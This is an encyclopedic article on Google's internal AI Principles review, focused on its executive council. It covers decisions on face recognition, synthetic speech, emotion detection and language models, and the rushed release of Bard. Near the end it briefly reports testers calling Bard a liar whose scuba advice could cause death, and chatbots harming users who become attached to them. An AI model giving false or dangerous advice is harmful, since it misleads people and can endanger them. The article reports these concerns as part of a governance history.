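# Google's Advanced Technology Review Council and its internal AI Principles review

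## The council, its members and the review process beneath it

The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC) is a committee of senior Google executives that has handled the hardest cases under the AI Principles, the rules for AI work that Google published in June 2018. Product teams and specialist reviewers handled ordinary questions about whether a product, research paper or customer deal complied with those rules. The council took cases that the reviewers referred to it and cases likely to set a precedent. It also made policies that were binding on several parts of the company, and it could have a project changed or stopped. The fullest description of the council is a single paragraph in the *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), one of Google's yearly reports on how it applies the principles. Press accounts add a few details and two names.

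### Project Maven and the AI Principles

Google published the principles during a dispute over military work. It had developed AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon under Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). More than 4,000 people signed the petition, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. About a week before the principles appeared, Google said that it would not renew the contract, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*.

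Work on the text began before the petition, though. Google dates the start of its "ethical charter" to 2017, and according to the company's staff biography, *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, Gennai co-wrote the principles that year with experts from several fields. So the protest may explain the timing of the principles, or the prominence of their weapons clause, better than why Google had them at all.

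Pichai set out seven objectives in a post on Google's blog on 7 June 2018. AI applications should benefit society, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, undergo careful safety testing, remain accountable to people, build in privacy, meet high scientific standards and be available for uses in keeping with the other principles. He then named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

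- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help others do so
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose runs against international law and human rights

These exclusions leave a good deal to judgement. Under the first, Google could still go ahead with a technology that carried a material risk of harm if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The third depends on what the accepted norms are. Pichai also said that Google would keep working with governments and the military in areas such as cybersecurity, recruitment and search and rescue. And the seventh objective came with a list of things to weigh: how easily someone could adapt the technology to a harmful use, whether it was unique or widely available, how large its effect would be,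 and whether Google was supplying a general tool or building something to order. Somebody at the company had to do this weighing, case by case. (Google rewrote the principles in February 2025, but the council's known decisions all fall under the 2018 text.)

In December 2018 Google announced a formal review structure with three groups. A responsible innovation team would handle daily operations and first assessments. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, would provide technical and professional knowledge. "A council of senior executives" would take the most complex and difficult issues, including decisions that affected several products. Google said it had deliberately kept the principles general so that reviewers would have to work out how to apply them and what to do when two of them conflicted. Nextgov's *Google Created a ‘Responsible Innovation Team’*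 (2018) presented the change as ending the practice of leaving ethical design to individual programmers.

The announcement came after reports that executives had bypassed normal procedure on Project Dragonfly, a planned censored search product for China, and had shut legal and security staff out of the discussions. A Google spokesperson confirmed to Business Insider that Dragonfly had not gone through the new review. Work on the project had begun before the announcement, so this is weak evidence of how the process worked later.

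Google did not use the council's present name in its December 2018 post or in its 2019 and 2020 progress reports, where it referred only to senior executives or a "senior council". Reuters used the name in September 2021, in a story that Claims Journal carried, and Google then used it in its 2021 report. The ATRC is almost certainly the same body as the executives of 2018, because Google credits it with the 2018 decision to hold back a general-purpose face recognition service, which that post had already described.

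### How a review ran

Any employee could request a review of a product, research paper, partnership or other idea. The central review team also went through the pipeline of research and customer deals and picked out projects with heightened risk for review, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020).

Reviewers then identified which principles were relevant to the project and looked for similar earlier cases. Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, compares this step to case law. The central team kept a library of past decisions and went back to them as new solutions emerged. For each product or deal, reviewers considered the best and worst possible outcomes and the scale, severity and likelihood of each. They also had outside benchmarks, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions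 Index.

Reviewers first consulted Google's own specialists in privacy, security or machine learning fairness, and asked the company's Employee Resource Groups for the views of communities with few members in the technology industry. They sometimes also consulted outside experts, such as the nonprofit BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which carried out a human rights assessment of a Google tool for recognising celebrities' faces.

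Much of the review work involved changing projects so that they could go ahead. Reviewers recommended tests or safeguards, the project team adjusted its plans, and once the two sides agreed, managers signed off on the changes. Google's 2019 *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* gives the example of Cloud AI Hub, an online repository where businesses could share ready-made machine learning components. Outsiders would supply much of the content, which made it hard for Google to check everything against the principles. Before Google launched the product, the team promised to remove problematic material, planned a reputation system for contributors and issued special terms of service.

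The central team could usually decide whether a project should proceed. If a case raised a hard question that might affect several products, it went to the senior executives for a final review. Their decision could then become a precedent. Google does not say who could refer a case to them or whether a team could appeal.

In one 2020 case, the review ended without reaching the council. Researchers from Google and the University of California, Berkeley had found five ways to fool a leading detector of deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos that falsely show a real person. The Google researcher asked for a review before publishing. A paper on the detector's weaknesses could help people evade it, but it could also help others build better detectors. The reviewers treated the findings and the working tool as separate risks. They approved the paper, which the researchers presented at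 a workshop on media forensics, but Google withheld the model used in the research.

### The three tiers

By 2021 Google was describing the whole review system as three tiers. The first was the product teams, which included specialists in user experience, privacy, and trust and safety (preventing abuse of a product).

The second tier consisted of dedicated review bodies. The central Responsible Innovation team served the whole company. Some divisions had their own committees, including Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other organisations, and Devices and Services, which makes hardware. The Health Ethics Committee, created in 2020, had members from bioethics, clinical medicine, law, research and business. It took the hardest cases from the Health Ethics Cafe, an informal forum where any employee could raise a bioethical question. The Privacy Advisory Council examined all projects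 for privacy concerns, whether or not they involved AI.

The council was the third tier. These tiers differed somewhat from the three groups of December 2018. The product teams, which had been outside the original structure, were now the first tier, and the senior experts no longer appeared as a group. Their absence was a real change on paper, since Google had written in 2019 that they had the authority to make launch decisions.

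The Responsible Innovation team did nearly all the routine work. Gennai founded it in 2018, after leading user research in Google's trust and safety group, and it began with half a dozen full-time employees. Its user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time, carried out assessments, developed standards and kept track of precedents. By 2021 Google counted hundreds of people across dozens of teams who took part in governing AI under the principles, a count that extended well beyond this team.

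The number of reviews also grew, from more than 100 in the first six months to hundreds in the following year. In 2022 Google expanded the team and moved it into the company's Office of Compliance and Integrity. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) presents this as a sign of maturity. The team carried out over 500 reviews in 2023, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Wired report. In early 2024, Gennai suddenly left the role and Google moved 90% of the team into trust and safety, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

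### Google Cloud's committees and the credit decision

Google Cloud had two committees in the second tier, which staff called "Iced Tea" and "Lemonaid". More is public about how they worked than about the council. Andrew Moore, who then led AI at Google Cloud, thought both names were acronyms whose meaning everyone had forgotten, as Kahn reported in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’* (2022).

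Iced Tea, formally the Responsible AI Product Review Committee, examined general building blocks that many customers might use. Moore's example was software to detect whether factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Managers might also use such software to obstruct a union, or a repressive government might adapt it to track dissidents, and Google had been wary of developing it. Lemonaid, the Deal Review Committee, reviewed systems that individual customers wanted Google to build. One customer had asked for a system that would use the breathing and tone of voice of callers to a support line to judge how stressed they were. Google declined because the risk of racial or ethnic bias was too great.

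Decisions about credit show how the two committees built on each other's work. In 2019 the product committee considered whether Google Cloud should offer a product to assess creditworthiness. It concluded that, with the technology and data then available, such a product could disadvantage people because of their gender or race, contrary to the principle on unfair bias. It reached the same conclusion when it reviewed the question again in mid-2020. Meanwhile, the deal committee received requests for custom systems of the same kind. Within about a year it turned down three, including one from a credit card company and one from a business lender. A financial services firm then made another request in September 2020.

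According to Claims Journal, Google Cloud expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. But the deal committee discussed the request for weeks and unanimously rejected it in October. The members reasoned that a system that learned from past lending might repeat past discrimination. They also adopted a policy of skipping all deals related to creditworthiness until Google could address the problem. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on both committees, and her counterpart in sales had been eager for a broader ruling. The pause was still in force when Google published its 2021 report.

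Google describes the deal committee as four senior executives from different functions, and all four had to agree on every decision. One member could therefore prevent the other three from either approving or rejecting a deal. Cases that split the committee presumably went to a higher level, since Google says the committee escalated decisions "as needed".

Reuters described a larger committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. Perhaps the four executives made the formal decision and the others advised them; Google mentions other staff who informed the discussions. Alternatively, the committee may have shrunk. In 2020 Google wrote that it had "a clear quorum structure", and a quorum makes more sense for a large group than for one in which all four members must agree.

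Google and Reuters both attribute the credit decision to Google Cloud's own committees, not to the council. The resulting policy applied only to Google Cloud, so there was no obvious need for a company-wide ruling. The decision is good evidence that reviewers at Google could turn away paying customers, but it isn't evidence about the ATRC.

### Who sat on the council

Google describes the council as "a rotating committee" of senior executives who worked in product, research and business roles and between them represented a wide range of the company. Reuters described it as a group of more than a dozen top executives and engineers. Neither account lists the members. When Google announced the review structure in 2018, 9to5Google noted that the company had not publicly named the leaders or members of any of the three groups.

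The press has since named two members. Jeff Dean was Google's senior vice president of research and artificial intelligence, and Kent Walker was its president of global affairs and chief legal officer. Both names come from a January 2023 New York Times article, which Khaleej Times reprinted, about Google's response to ChatGPT. The article mentions them in passing, in connection with a December 2022 council meeting.

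Dean ran the research that produced many of the technologies the council would have to judge. Walker led global affairs, which included the Responsible Innovation team, so the reviewers who prepared cases worked in his division. Two names out of more than a dozen are too few to infer how the council as a whole leaned.

Several basic facts are not public:

- who chaired the council, or whether it had a chair
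- the other members and the exact number of seats
- how often members rotated, and who chose them
- whether the council voted, and by what majority
- how often it met

The unanimity rule applies to Google Cloud's deal committee, and nothing suggests that the council shared it. Google said in 2020 that review teams met "at a regular cadence", but that does not show how often the executives met. In 2019, Google wrote that it had given a leadership version of its ethics course to senior members of the governance structure who advised on especially difficult decisions, a group that probably included the council.

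It is also unclear how long the council stayed at the top of the review process. Cooke, *How Google Cloud thinks about (Responsible Gen)AI*, still shows it there. A Google policy official prepared these slides for an association of US state legislatures. They are undated but mention products from 2023. They reuse the chart from the 2021 report, so they are only weak evidence that the council was active when they were made.

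### The external council with a similar name

People easily confuse the ATRC with the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), which Google announced and abandoned within ten days in 2019. The ATRC was made up of Google executives and could stop a project, while ATEAC's members were outsiders who could only give advice. Google also had "Advanced Technology Advisors", a title the philosopher Shannon Vallor held while working with the Responsible Innovation team, according to Google's staff profile *Shannon Vallor*.

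In December 2018, Google promised an external advisory group to complement its internal reviews. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, announced eight members on 26 March: academics in fields from mathematics to philosophy, a former US deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone and automation company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned for them to meet four times that year and to publish a summary of their discussions. On 1 April, a group of employees called for James's removal over her views on transgender people, other LGBTQ people and immigrants, in a statement preserved as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James*. The appointment also prompted a resignation, according to ITPro's *Google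 scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*, and on 4 April Google ended the council before it had met. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, one of the eight, regretted the decision in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. She recalled that the members were to spend a full day of their first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. Google presumably still had the policy, she wrote, but no outside panel had tested it. She also stressed that the council was never an ethics board and was never meant to have executive control over Google.

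## Decisions on face recognition, synthetic speech and emotion detection

Google's executives took a position on face recognition in 2018, before the company ended ATEAC in April 2019. It is the earliest decision that Google attributes to the Advanced Technology Review Council, and it shaped a later case, the Celebrity Recognition API.

### A general-purpose face recognition service

According to Google's 2020 report, customers in a range of sectors had asked Google Cloud for face recognition, which it had never made generally available. Google Cloud's product reviewers recommended against offering a general-purpose face recognition API, which would have let outside developers add the technology to many kinds of products, and their recommendation went to the council.

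Google Cloud already sold face detection, which finds whether and where a face appears in a picture but doesn't identify the person. Identification software searches a database of known people for a match, so it can name a stranger. Google's *Response to Request for Information* (2022), written for the White House science office, defines both, along with two techniques that fall between them. Clustering groups pictures that seem to show the same person without working out who it is, as Google Photos does. Authentication compares a person with one stored template, for example to unlock a phone.

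In that letter, Google's main concern about misuse was mass surveillance, particularly of people who did not know about it or had not agreed to it. Google also warned that a false match could lead to a wrongful accusation, and that accuracy might be lower for some genders, skin tones and ages. Google wrote the letter more than three years after the decision, so these may not be exactly the reasons the council had.

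The council affirmed the Google Cloud proposal, according to Google's 2021 report. Google would not offer the API "before working through important technology and policy questions", and the council advised the team to build narrowly focused products instead. The executives were agreeing with their reviewers, whose recommendation came from inside the division that would have sold the product. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how the council behaved when a business unit wanted to go ahead.

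Google made the decision public on 13 December 2018, near the end of a blog post about AI projects in Asia. It wrote that, "unlike some other companies", its cloud division had chosen not to offer such APIs for the time being. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* named Kent Walker as the post's author and placed Google closer to Microsoft than to Amazon on the issue. In its six-month update on the AI Principles, Google wrote that it had decided to "hold off" on offering them. Neither post credited the executives with the decision.

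The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) responded the same day with *Comment on Google’s Commitment Not to Sell a Facial Recognition Surveillance Product* (2018), in which Nicole Ozer of its California branch called the announcement "a strong first step" and a victory for the employees who had pushed for the AI Principles. She also promised to keep up the pressure on Google and again called on Amazon and Microsoft to stop providing face surveillance to the government. The day before, Amazon had told the New York City Council that it supplied its face recognition product to various government agencies.

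Google had put only a general-purpose API on hold. The ACLU interpreted this as a promise not to sell a surveillance product until the dangers were addressed, but Google's wording might still have allowed a narrow product that police could use.

In a letter to Pichai and Walker dated 15 January 2019, a coalition of civil rights groups asked Google to commit fully to not releasing any face recognition product that governments could use (Human Rights Watch, 2019). They argued that the technology's dangers "can only be fully addressed by stopping its use by governments", because officials could use it to follow people to a protest or a place of worship. On this view, no amount of work on Google's "technology and policy questions" would make a sale to a government acceptable.

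As of July 2026, Google's published policy, *Our approach to facial recognition*, does not include that commitment or any other pledge about a general-purpose API, even a temporary one. Google first issued the policy in 2019, according to a Google case study. In it, the company describes itself as cautious about using face recognition in its own products or offering it to others. It lists five things for its teams to consider: the intended use, consent and control, the handling of data, the model's performance and the user interface. It also argues against universal accuracy requirements, since a phone lock needs a higher standard than an app that matches selfies to art portraits.

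The policy on Google's face recognition page still rules out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and Google attributes this rule to its AI Principles and its privacy and security principles. But the AI Principles no longer contain the surveillance pledge, which Google removed on 4 February 2025, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). The new text mentions "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", a reference that NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* calls "almost meaningless".

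Google has nonetheless continued to hold back on the original product. In August 2026, *Detect faces*, a page in the documentation for Google Cloud's image analysis service, still stated that the service did not support recognition of specific individuals.

Despite the 2018 decision, Google offers face recognition on some of its own devices. Nest Hub Max, a home display, has a feature called Face Match that can recognise members of a household and show each their own calendar or messages. Google left the feature off by default, and after setup the matching takes place on the device. Nest security cameras have a related feature that lets the owner label familiar faces and get an alert when those people appear. Google emphasises that the user opts in, but that user is the camera's owner, who may not be the person in front of it.

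### The Celebrity Recognition API

Under the council's advice to build narrow products, Google Cloud could still sell some face recognition. Media companies wanted to search their film and video libraries without slow, expensive tagging by hand. Google Cloud proposed a tool that would compare faces in the footage with a database of licensed celebrity images to identify who appeared in each frame or scene.

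Google describes the product as "drawing on" the 2018 decision, which established what the team could not build and what kind of alternative to look for. Google gives its approach to face recognition as the example of a precedent in its one-page outline of the review process.

The nonprofit BSR assessed the human rights impact of Google's Celebrity Recognition API while the tool was in development. The public document, BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019), is a four-page executive summary. BSR based its method on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, including consultation with people the product might affect. Google paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control.

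BSR found several problems that are easy to miss in a product about famous people. Nobody agrees on who counts as a celebrity, so a database might include children. An actor may have signed away the use of their image without understanding what that would allow. Celebrities also attract much more harassment than most people, and someone could use labelled images to make misleading or threatening material about them. BSR considered mainstream films less risky than news, material uploaded by users or recordings from closed-circuit television.

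Another concern was that governments might order a media company to remove footage of politically active celebrities, or to hand over information about where someone had been, once officials knew the company could find a particular person in its archive.

The product that Barnes and Schwartz (2019), in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*, announced on 30 October 2019 had these limits:

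- Customers had to pass a manual review showing that they were an established media or entertainment company, or a partner of one, with an approved use.
- They could use the tool only on professionally produced content, such as films, television programmes and sports events.
- The database covered a fixed list of several thousand people, such as actors and athletes who made their living mainly by choosing to appear on screen.
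- Customers could not add anyone to the list, even for private use.
- Celebrities could ask Google to remove them.

Most of these limits match BSR's recommendations. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019), BSR's own account of the project, lists the restrictions on customers, content and celebrities, and the right to opt out, among the recommendations that Google adopted before launch. The ban on adding people is not in that list or in the executive summary, and may have come from Google's own reviewers. It was arguably the most important limit, because a customer who could upload new faces would have had something close to the general-purpose service that the council had put on hold.

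Enforcement was harder. BSR noted that Google had little insight into how customers used the API, and recommended talking with them regularly to uncover misuse. It also pointed out that a customer Google turned away could go to a competitor with fewer controls, so it thought industry standards or regulation might be necessary.

The assessment did not cover the tool's accuracy, which was reviewed separately. Google reported that it had done "extensive fairness testing", but BSR's endorsement is not evidence that the tool recognised celebrities of different races equally well. Google's 2020 report also credits BSR with recommending a grievance mechanism that the product team adopted. In its published summary, BSR addresses that recommendation to media companies and presumes that celebrities would find it easier to complain to those companies than to Google. The full assessment may contain more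 on this.

Google's accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. In its 2022 letter, Google wrote that it had commissioned BSR in 2018 and that the decision against a general-purpose API followed from that assessment. BSR, however, dated its summary October 2019 and described the work as an assessment for the celebrity product. Perhaps BSR's early findings reached the council in 2018, or perhaps Google combined two stages in its later account.

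According to the 2021 report, Google Cloud developed the API, "sought approval from the ATRC, and then released" it. The council evidently approved the release, but Google does not say when it did so or whether the executives added their own conditions.

Google closed the service on 16 September 2025, a year after announcing the end of both versions, according to Google Cloud's notice for images and its *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*. Neither notice gives a reason. Google also plans to shut down the whole video analysis API in September 2027 and recommends that customers move to Gemini, its family of general AI models.

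Gemini can also recognise celebrities. Max Woolf (2025), who blogs as minimaxir, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on several photographs. It named Barack Obama, named Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg in the right order, and identified four actors in costume on a film poster released after its training data ended. For a picture of Woolf himself, its output was that the image contained no notable people. In June 2026, Google told developers in Google Cloud's *Image understanding* that its models "aren't meant to be used to identify people who aren't celebrities".

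Google still distinguishes between celebrities and everyone else, but much more loosely. Celebrity Recognition had a fixed list, an opt-out and a manual check on each customer. The Gemini guidance appears in a list of limitations, which also includes the models' difficulty with locating objects in pictures. Google does not say there whether the council considered the change.

### Text-to-speech models

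Google's handling of synthetic speech began with a research paper, *Sample Efficient Adaptive Text-to-Speech* (2018), which describes a way to imitate a new speaker from a small amount of recorded speech. The researchers first trained WaveNet, a neural network that generates audio, on many voices. They then adapted it to a new voice by adjusting either the whole model or only the numbers that represented the speaker. For comparison, they also trained a second network to predict those numbers from the recordings.

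The method might help people who have lost their voices to illness or surgery. It might also help someone impersonate another person or get past a voice-activated security system. Google explained in its 2019 report that reviewers considered both uses, and whether the model could copy voices of some ages, accents or genders more easily than others.

The reviewers concluded that the potential for misuse was limited. The method needed higher-quality recordings than arbitrary internet clips would provide, and listeners could still tell the copies from the real speaker. Google therefore approved the paper. Because of the risk of overall harm, it did not plan to release the models or the code for making them from arbitrary recordings. Reviewers later made much the same distinction between publication and release for the deepfake detector research.

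Google does not mention the executives in its account of this review. They became involved when several other text-to-speech projects raised similar questions and reviewers escalated them. According to the 2020 report, a "senior executive council" then set a company-wide approach, which included not open-sourcing text-to-speech models because people might use them to cause harm. The council was almost certainly the ATRC, but Google does not list the rule among the ATRC's decisions in its 2021 report.

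Reviewers had considered only one method when they decided on the paper, and they relied partly on its shortcomings. The executives' company-wide rule covered text-to-speech models in general, so a research team could no longer argue for releasing its own model by saying it was too crude to fool anyone.

The rule did not stop Google from selling synthetic speech. According to the 2020 report, the executives' policies shaped the speech features in Google Lens and Google Cloud's Text-to-Speech service. Google has more control over a service that runs on its own computers. It can refuse a customer or change the service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

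Google later sold voice copying on these terms. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documentation describes a service that builds a synthetic voice from a customer's recordings. The documentation provides a consent statement in each supported language, in which the speaker claims ownership of the voice and agrees to its use. Tech Edition (2025) reported that Google also restricted how customers could use Chirp 3, and that the head of Google Cloud, Thomas Kurian, said the company was still working through some of the issues with its safety team. Microsoft had reached a similar arrangement earlier. Its ethics panel debated a voice-copying product for more than two years before approving a full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verified the subject's consent, according to the Reuters story in Claims Journal.

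In April 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* (Meshram and Gubin, 2026) announced a newer speech model with finer control over expression. Google offers it through its APIs and watermarks all of its output to make the speech easier to detect (SiliconANGLE, 2026). These products are consistent with the rule against open-sourcing, although they don't prove it is still in force. The watermark also suggests that Google no longer relies on listeners to tell synthetic speech from real speech, as its reviewers did with the 2018 method.

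### Emotion detection

Since 2015 Google Cloud had offered a service that rated faces in photographs for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. It planned to add 13 more emotions, including embarrassment and contentment. In September 2021 Reuters reported that Google had blocked these additions. Reuters attributed the decisions to two different bodies.

The ATRC made the broader ruling in 2020, when it held back new services related to reading emotion. Jen Gennai told Reuters that the council had decided that inferring emotions could be insensitive, because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings, and that it also had other reasons, which the story does not give.

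Iced Tea, Google Cloud's product committee, blocked the 13 planned emotions. After the ATRC's ruling, in 2021, it also placed the four original ones under review. Reuters does not date the block, so Iced Tea may have been applying the council's ruling, or it may have acted first and prompted the council to look at the wider question, as Google Cloud's reviewers had with face recognition. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* reports the council's ruling and the review of the existing service but omits the 13 blocked emotions.

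The account depends on interviews with two insiders, Gennai and Pizzo Frey. Reuters had already reported the ruling, but Google's 2021 report did not list it among the council's decisions.

A few months later, Google was more permissive in its letter to the White House science office. It wrote that software for interpreting expressions could help blind people, or autistic people who wanted to learn to recognise emotions, but that using it to infer criminal intent could cause serious harm. It recommended judging the technology together with its use. The cultural objection Gennai described is more basic because it also applies to helpful products, which can misread expressions too.

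Gennai and Pizzo Frey had also told Reuters that Google Cloud might soon replace the original service with one that would describe movements such as a smile or a frown without interpreting them. That had not happened by August 2026, when the Google Cloud documentation still listed "emotional state" among the facial attributes the service could detect and still offered ratings for joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

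## Decisions on language models before and after ChatGPT

The council was more permissive about large language models than it had been about face recognition or emotion detection. In 2021 it ruled that research on the models "could continue cautiously" but that Google should not launch any of them without a full AI Principles review. Google gave the ruling one sentence in its 2021 report. Less than two years later, Google opened a chatbot to the public, although two of its reviewers had reportedly advised against it.

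### What the ruling required

The ruling required a language model to go through a review before Google launched it. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside Google Cloud, according to Insurance Journal's reprint of the story, *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*. If they were right, the ruling was stricter than Google's usual practice. Research papers did need a review, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics or children went through a "sensitive topics" check by Jen Gennai's Responsible Innovation team. Bloomberg did not mention a compulsory review for language models. The employees may have overlooked the council's rule, or few people at Google may have known about it.

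The ruling, as Google published it, set no standard for models to meet. Google did not explain how a full review differed from an ordinary one, who would decide if the reviewers objected, or how cautious the research had to be. It also did not define a launch. A new feature in Google Search is clearly a launch and a demonstration at a conference probably is not, but a trial with outside users might or might not count as one.

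Google had recently been through a public dispute over research on these models. In late 2020 it stopped Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team, from publishing a paper warning that large language models could produce abusive or discriminatory text. The New York Times recalled the episode in an April 2023 story, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gebru said Google fired her after she refused to retract the paper and complained about how the company had handled it. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In its 2021 report, Google wrote that it had changed its research review process after "a prominent researcher" left, but it did not connect the change to the council's ruling.

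Disputes continued after the change. In January 2022, according to the Times, Google refused to let El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a part-time employee and university professor, publish a paper arguing that the largest models were more vulnerable to attack and posed unusual privacy risks. Reviewers asked for substantial changes, and El Mhamdi released the paper through the École Polytechnique instead. The council allowed research on language models to continue, but Google limited what its researchers could publish about the models' dangers.

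### Meena and LaMDA

Google had kept a chatbot from the public before the council ruled. The team behind Meena, a project started by Google engineer Daniel De Freitas, wanted at least a limited release, like the one OpenAI had given its model GPT-2. Google's leadership refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager quoted in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that Google had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

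The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021, Pichai played two recorded conversations with it at Google's annual conference. It answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. Google has not disclosed whether the council ruled before or after that demonstration.

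Executives still would not let the public try LaMDA. When De Freitas and his colleague Noam Shazeer prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay but did not promise a release, according to the same Fox Business story. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character. The people who described these refusals attributed them to Google's leadership or unnamed executives, and none mentioned the council. Some council members may have been involved, but that is a guess.

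In its 2022 report, Google counted "eleven distinct AI Principles reviews" of LaMDA. The reviews took place as Google gradually opened the model to outsiders through AI Test Kitchen, an online space where people could try experimental applications of it. Google said it was concerned about fairness, factual accuracy and people's tendency to see human traits in a machine. The central reviews team probably carried out most or all of the eleven reviews, since the figure appears in a passage about that team. Google did not credit any of them to the council or explain what each one covered or what changed as a result.

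The eleven reviews suggest that Google took the 2021 ruling seriously, but they were not the only obstacle to releasing LaMDA. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that the model was sentient, said Google considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference but dropped the idea when his conclusions began to cause controversy internally. He is not a neutral witness, since Google later fired him for publishing conversations with LaMDA. The company said his concerns lacked merit.

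Google was similarly cautious with Imagen, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions and inherits some of the biases of the language models it relies on. At first, even employees testing Google's image models could not generate people, and they complained, partly because competing models allowed it. Researchers then produced 20,000 synthetic faces to check whether existing software could detect and block photorealistic faces. Google later allowed pictures of people as long as their faces were not realistic. But it decided not to release Imagen, which tended to show people with lighter skin and to portray professions according to Western gender stereotypes.

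### The council's meeting in December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google's staff soon asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had already had LaMDA for some time. At a company meeting in December, Jeff Dean, one of the council's two known members, answered that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and had to move more conservatively, according to Newsio. He said the technology was not ready for a broad rollout, but he also wanted to get it into real products. Pichai said at the same meeting that Google needed to be "bold and responsible".

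The New York Times reported in January 2023, based on a slide presentation it had seen, that the council met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. Its members discussed plans for products that Google expected to show at its conference the following May. The article, as reprinted in Khaleej Times, names two of them: Image Generation Studio, for creating and editing pictures, and a third version of AI Test Kitchen. The slides also listed a shopping tool for trying on clothes, a YouTube feature for creating backgrounds and a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, but the Times did not say whether the council discussed those.

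The Times reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, reviewed the company's AI strategy that month at Pichai's invitation and approved plans to put more chatbot features into the search engine. It reported no other approvals, by the council or anyone else.

Pichai had declared a "code red", and the presentation described several ways to release products faster. Under an initiative called "Green Lane", the employees who checked whether technology was fair and ethical were to approve products more quickly. Google would also find ways for AI teams to conduct their own reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. It would prioritize accuracy and safety in a planned demonstration of chatbot search, but apply less strict standards to other products, where it would try to curb problems such as toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. Lily Lin, a Google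 spokesperson, told the Times that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe, and was considering its broader effects on society.

Letting teams review their own language models would be hard to reconcile with the council's 2021 ruling, since a model reviewed that way has presumably not gone through a full AI Principles review. But the Times did not report which products qualified for self-review, or whether the council itself had agreed to accept more risk.

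Three months later, the Times reported how Pichai's instructions reached the council. Kent Walker, the council's other known member, met with its research and safety executives and told them that Pichai was pushing hard to release Google's AI. Gennai attended and later described the meeting to her staff in a recording that the Times reviewed. She said Walker called this "the company priority" and said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." He told the executives to fast-track AI projects. Gennai said some replied that they would maintain safety standards.

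The recording is good evidence that the meeting took place and that Gennai understood it as an order to speed up. But she was recalling Walker's words, and the Times did not print a response from him. The Times reported only that the meeting came after ChatGPT's release, so it is unclear whether this was the December session described in the slides. Google's spokesman, Brian Gabriel, said in a general statement that responsible AI remained a top priority and that the company was using its principles and internal governance to share its advances responsibly.

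In December, Gennai told her team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster, according to Bloomberg. Google scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough to launch on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Other employees told Bloomberg that managers had instructed safety and ethics staff not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools. Google responded that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that applied the AI Principles.

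### The disputed review of Bard

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology, on 6 February 2023. One employee who tested it before its public release called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. Some others at the company thought Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

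The Responsible Innovation team had already documented that chatbots could give false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people harass others on a large scale. In March, two of the team's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended blocking its release, two people told the Times. Those people said that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources likewise said that she had overruled an evaluation that found Bard unready because it could cause harm.

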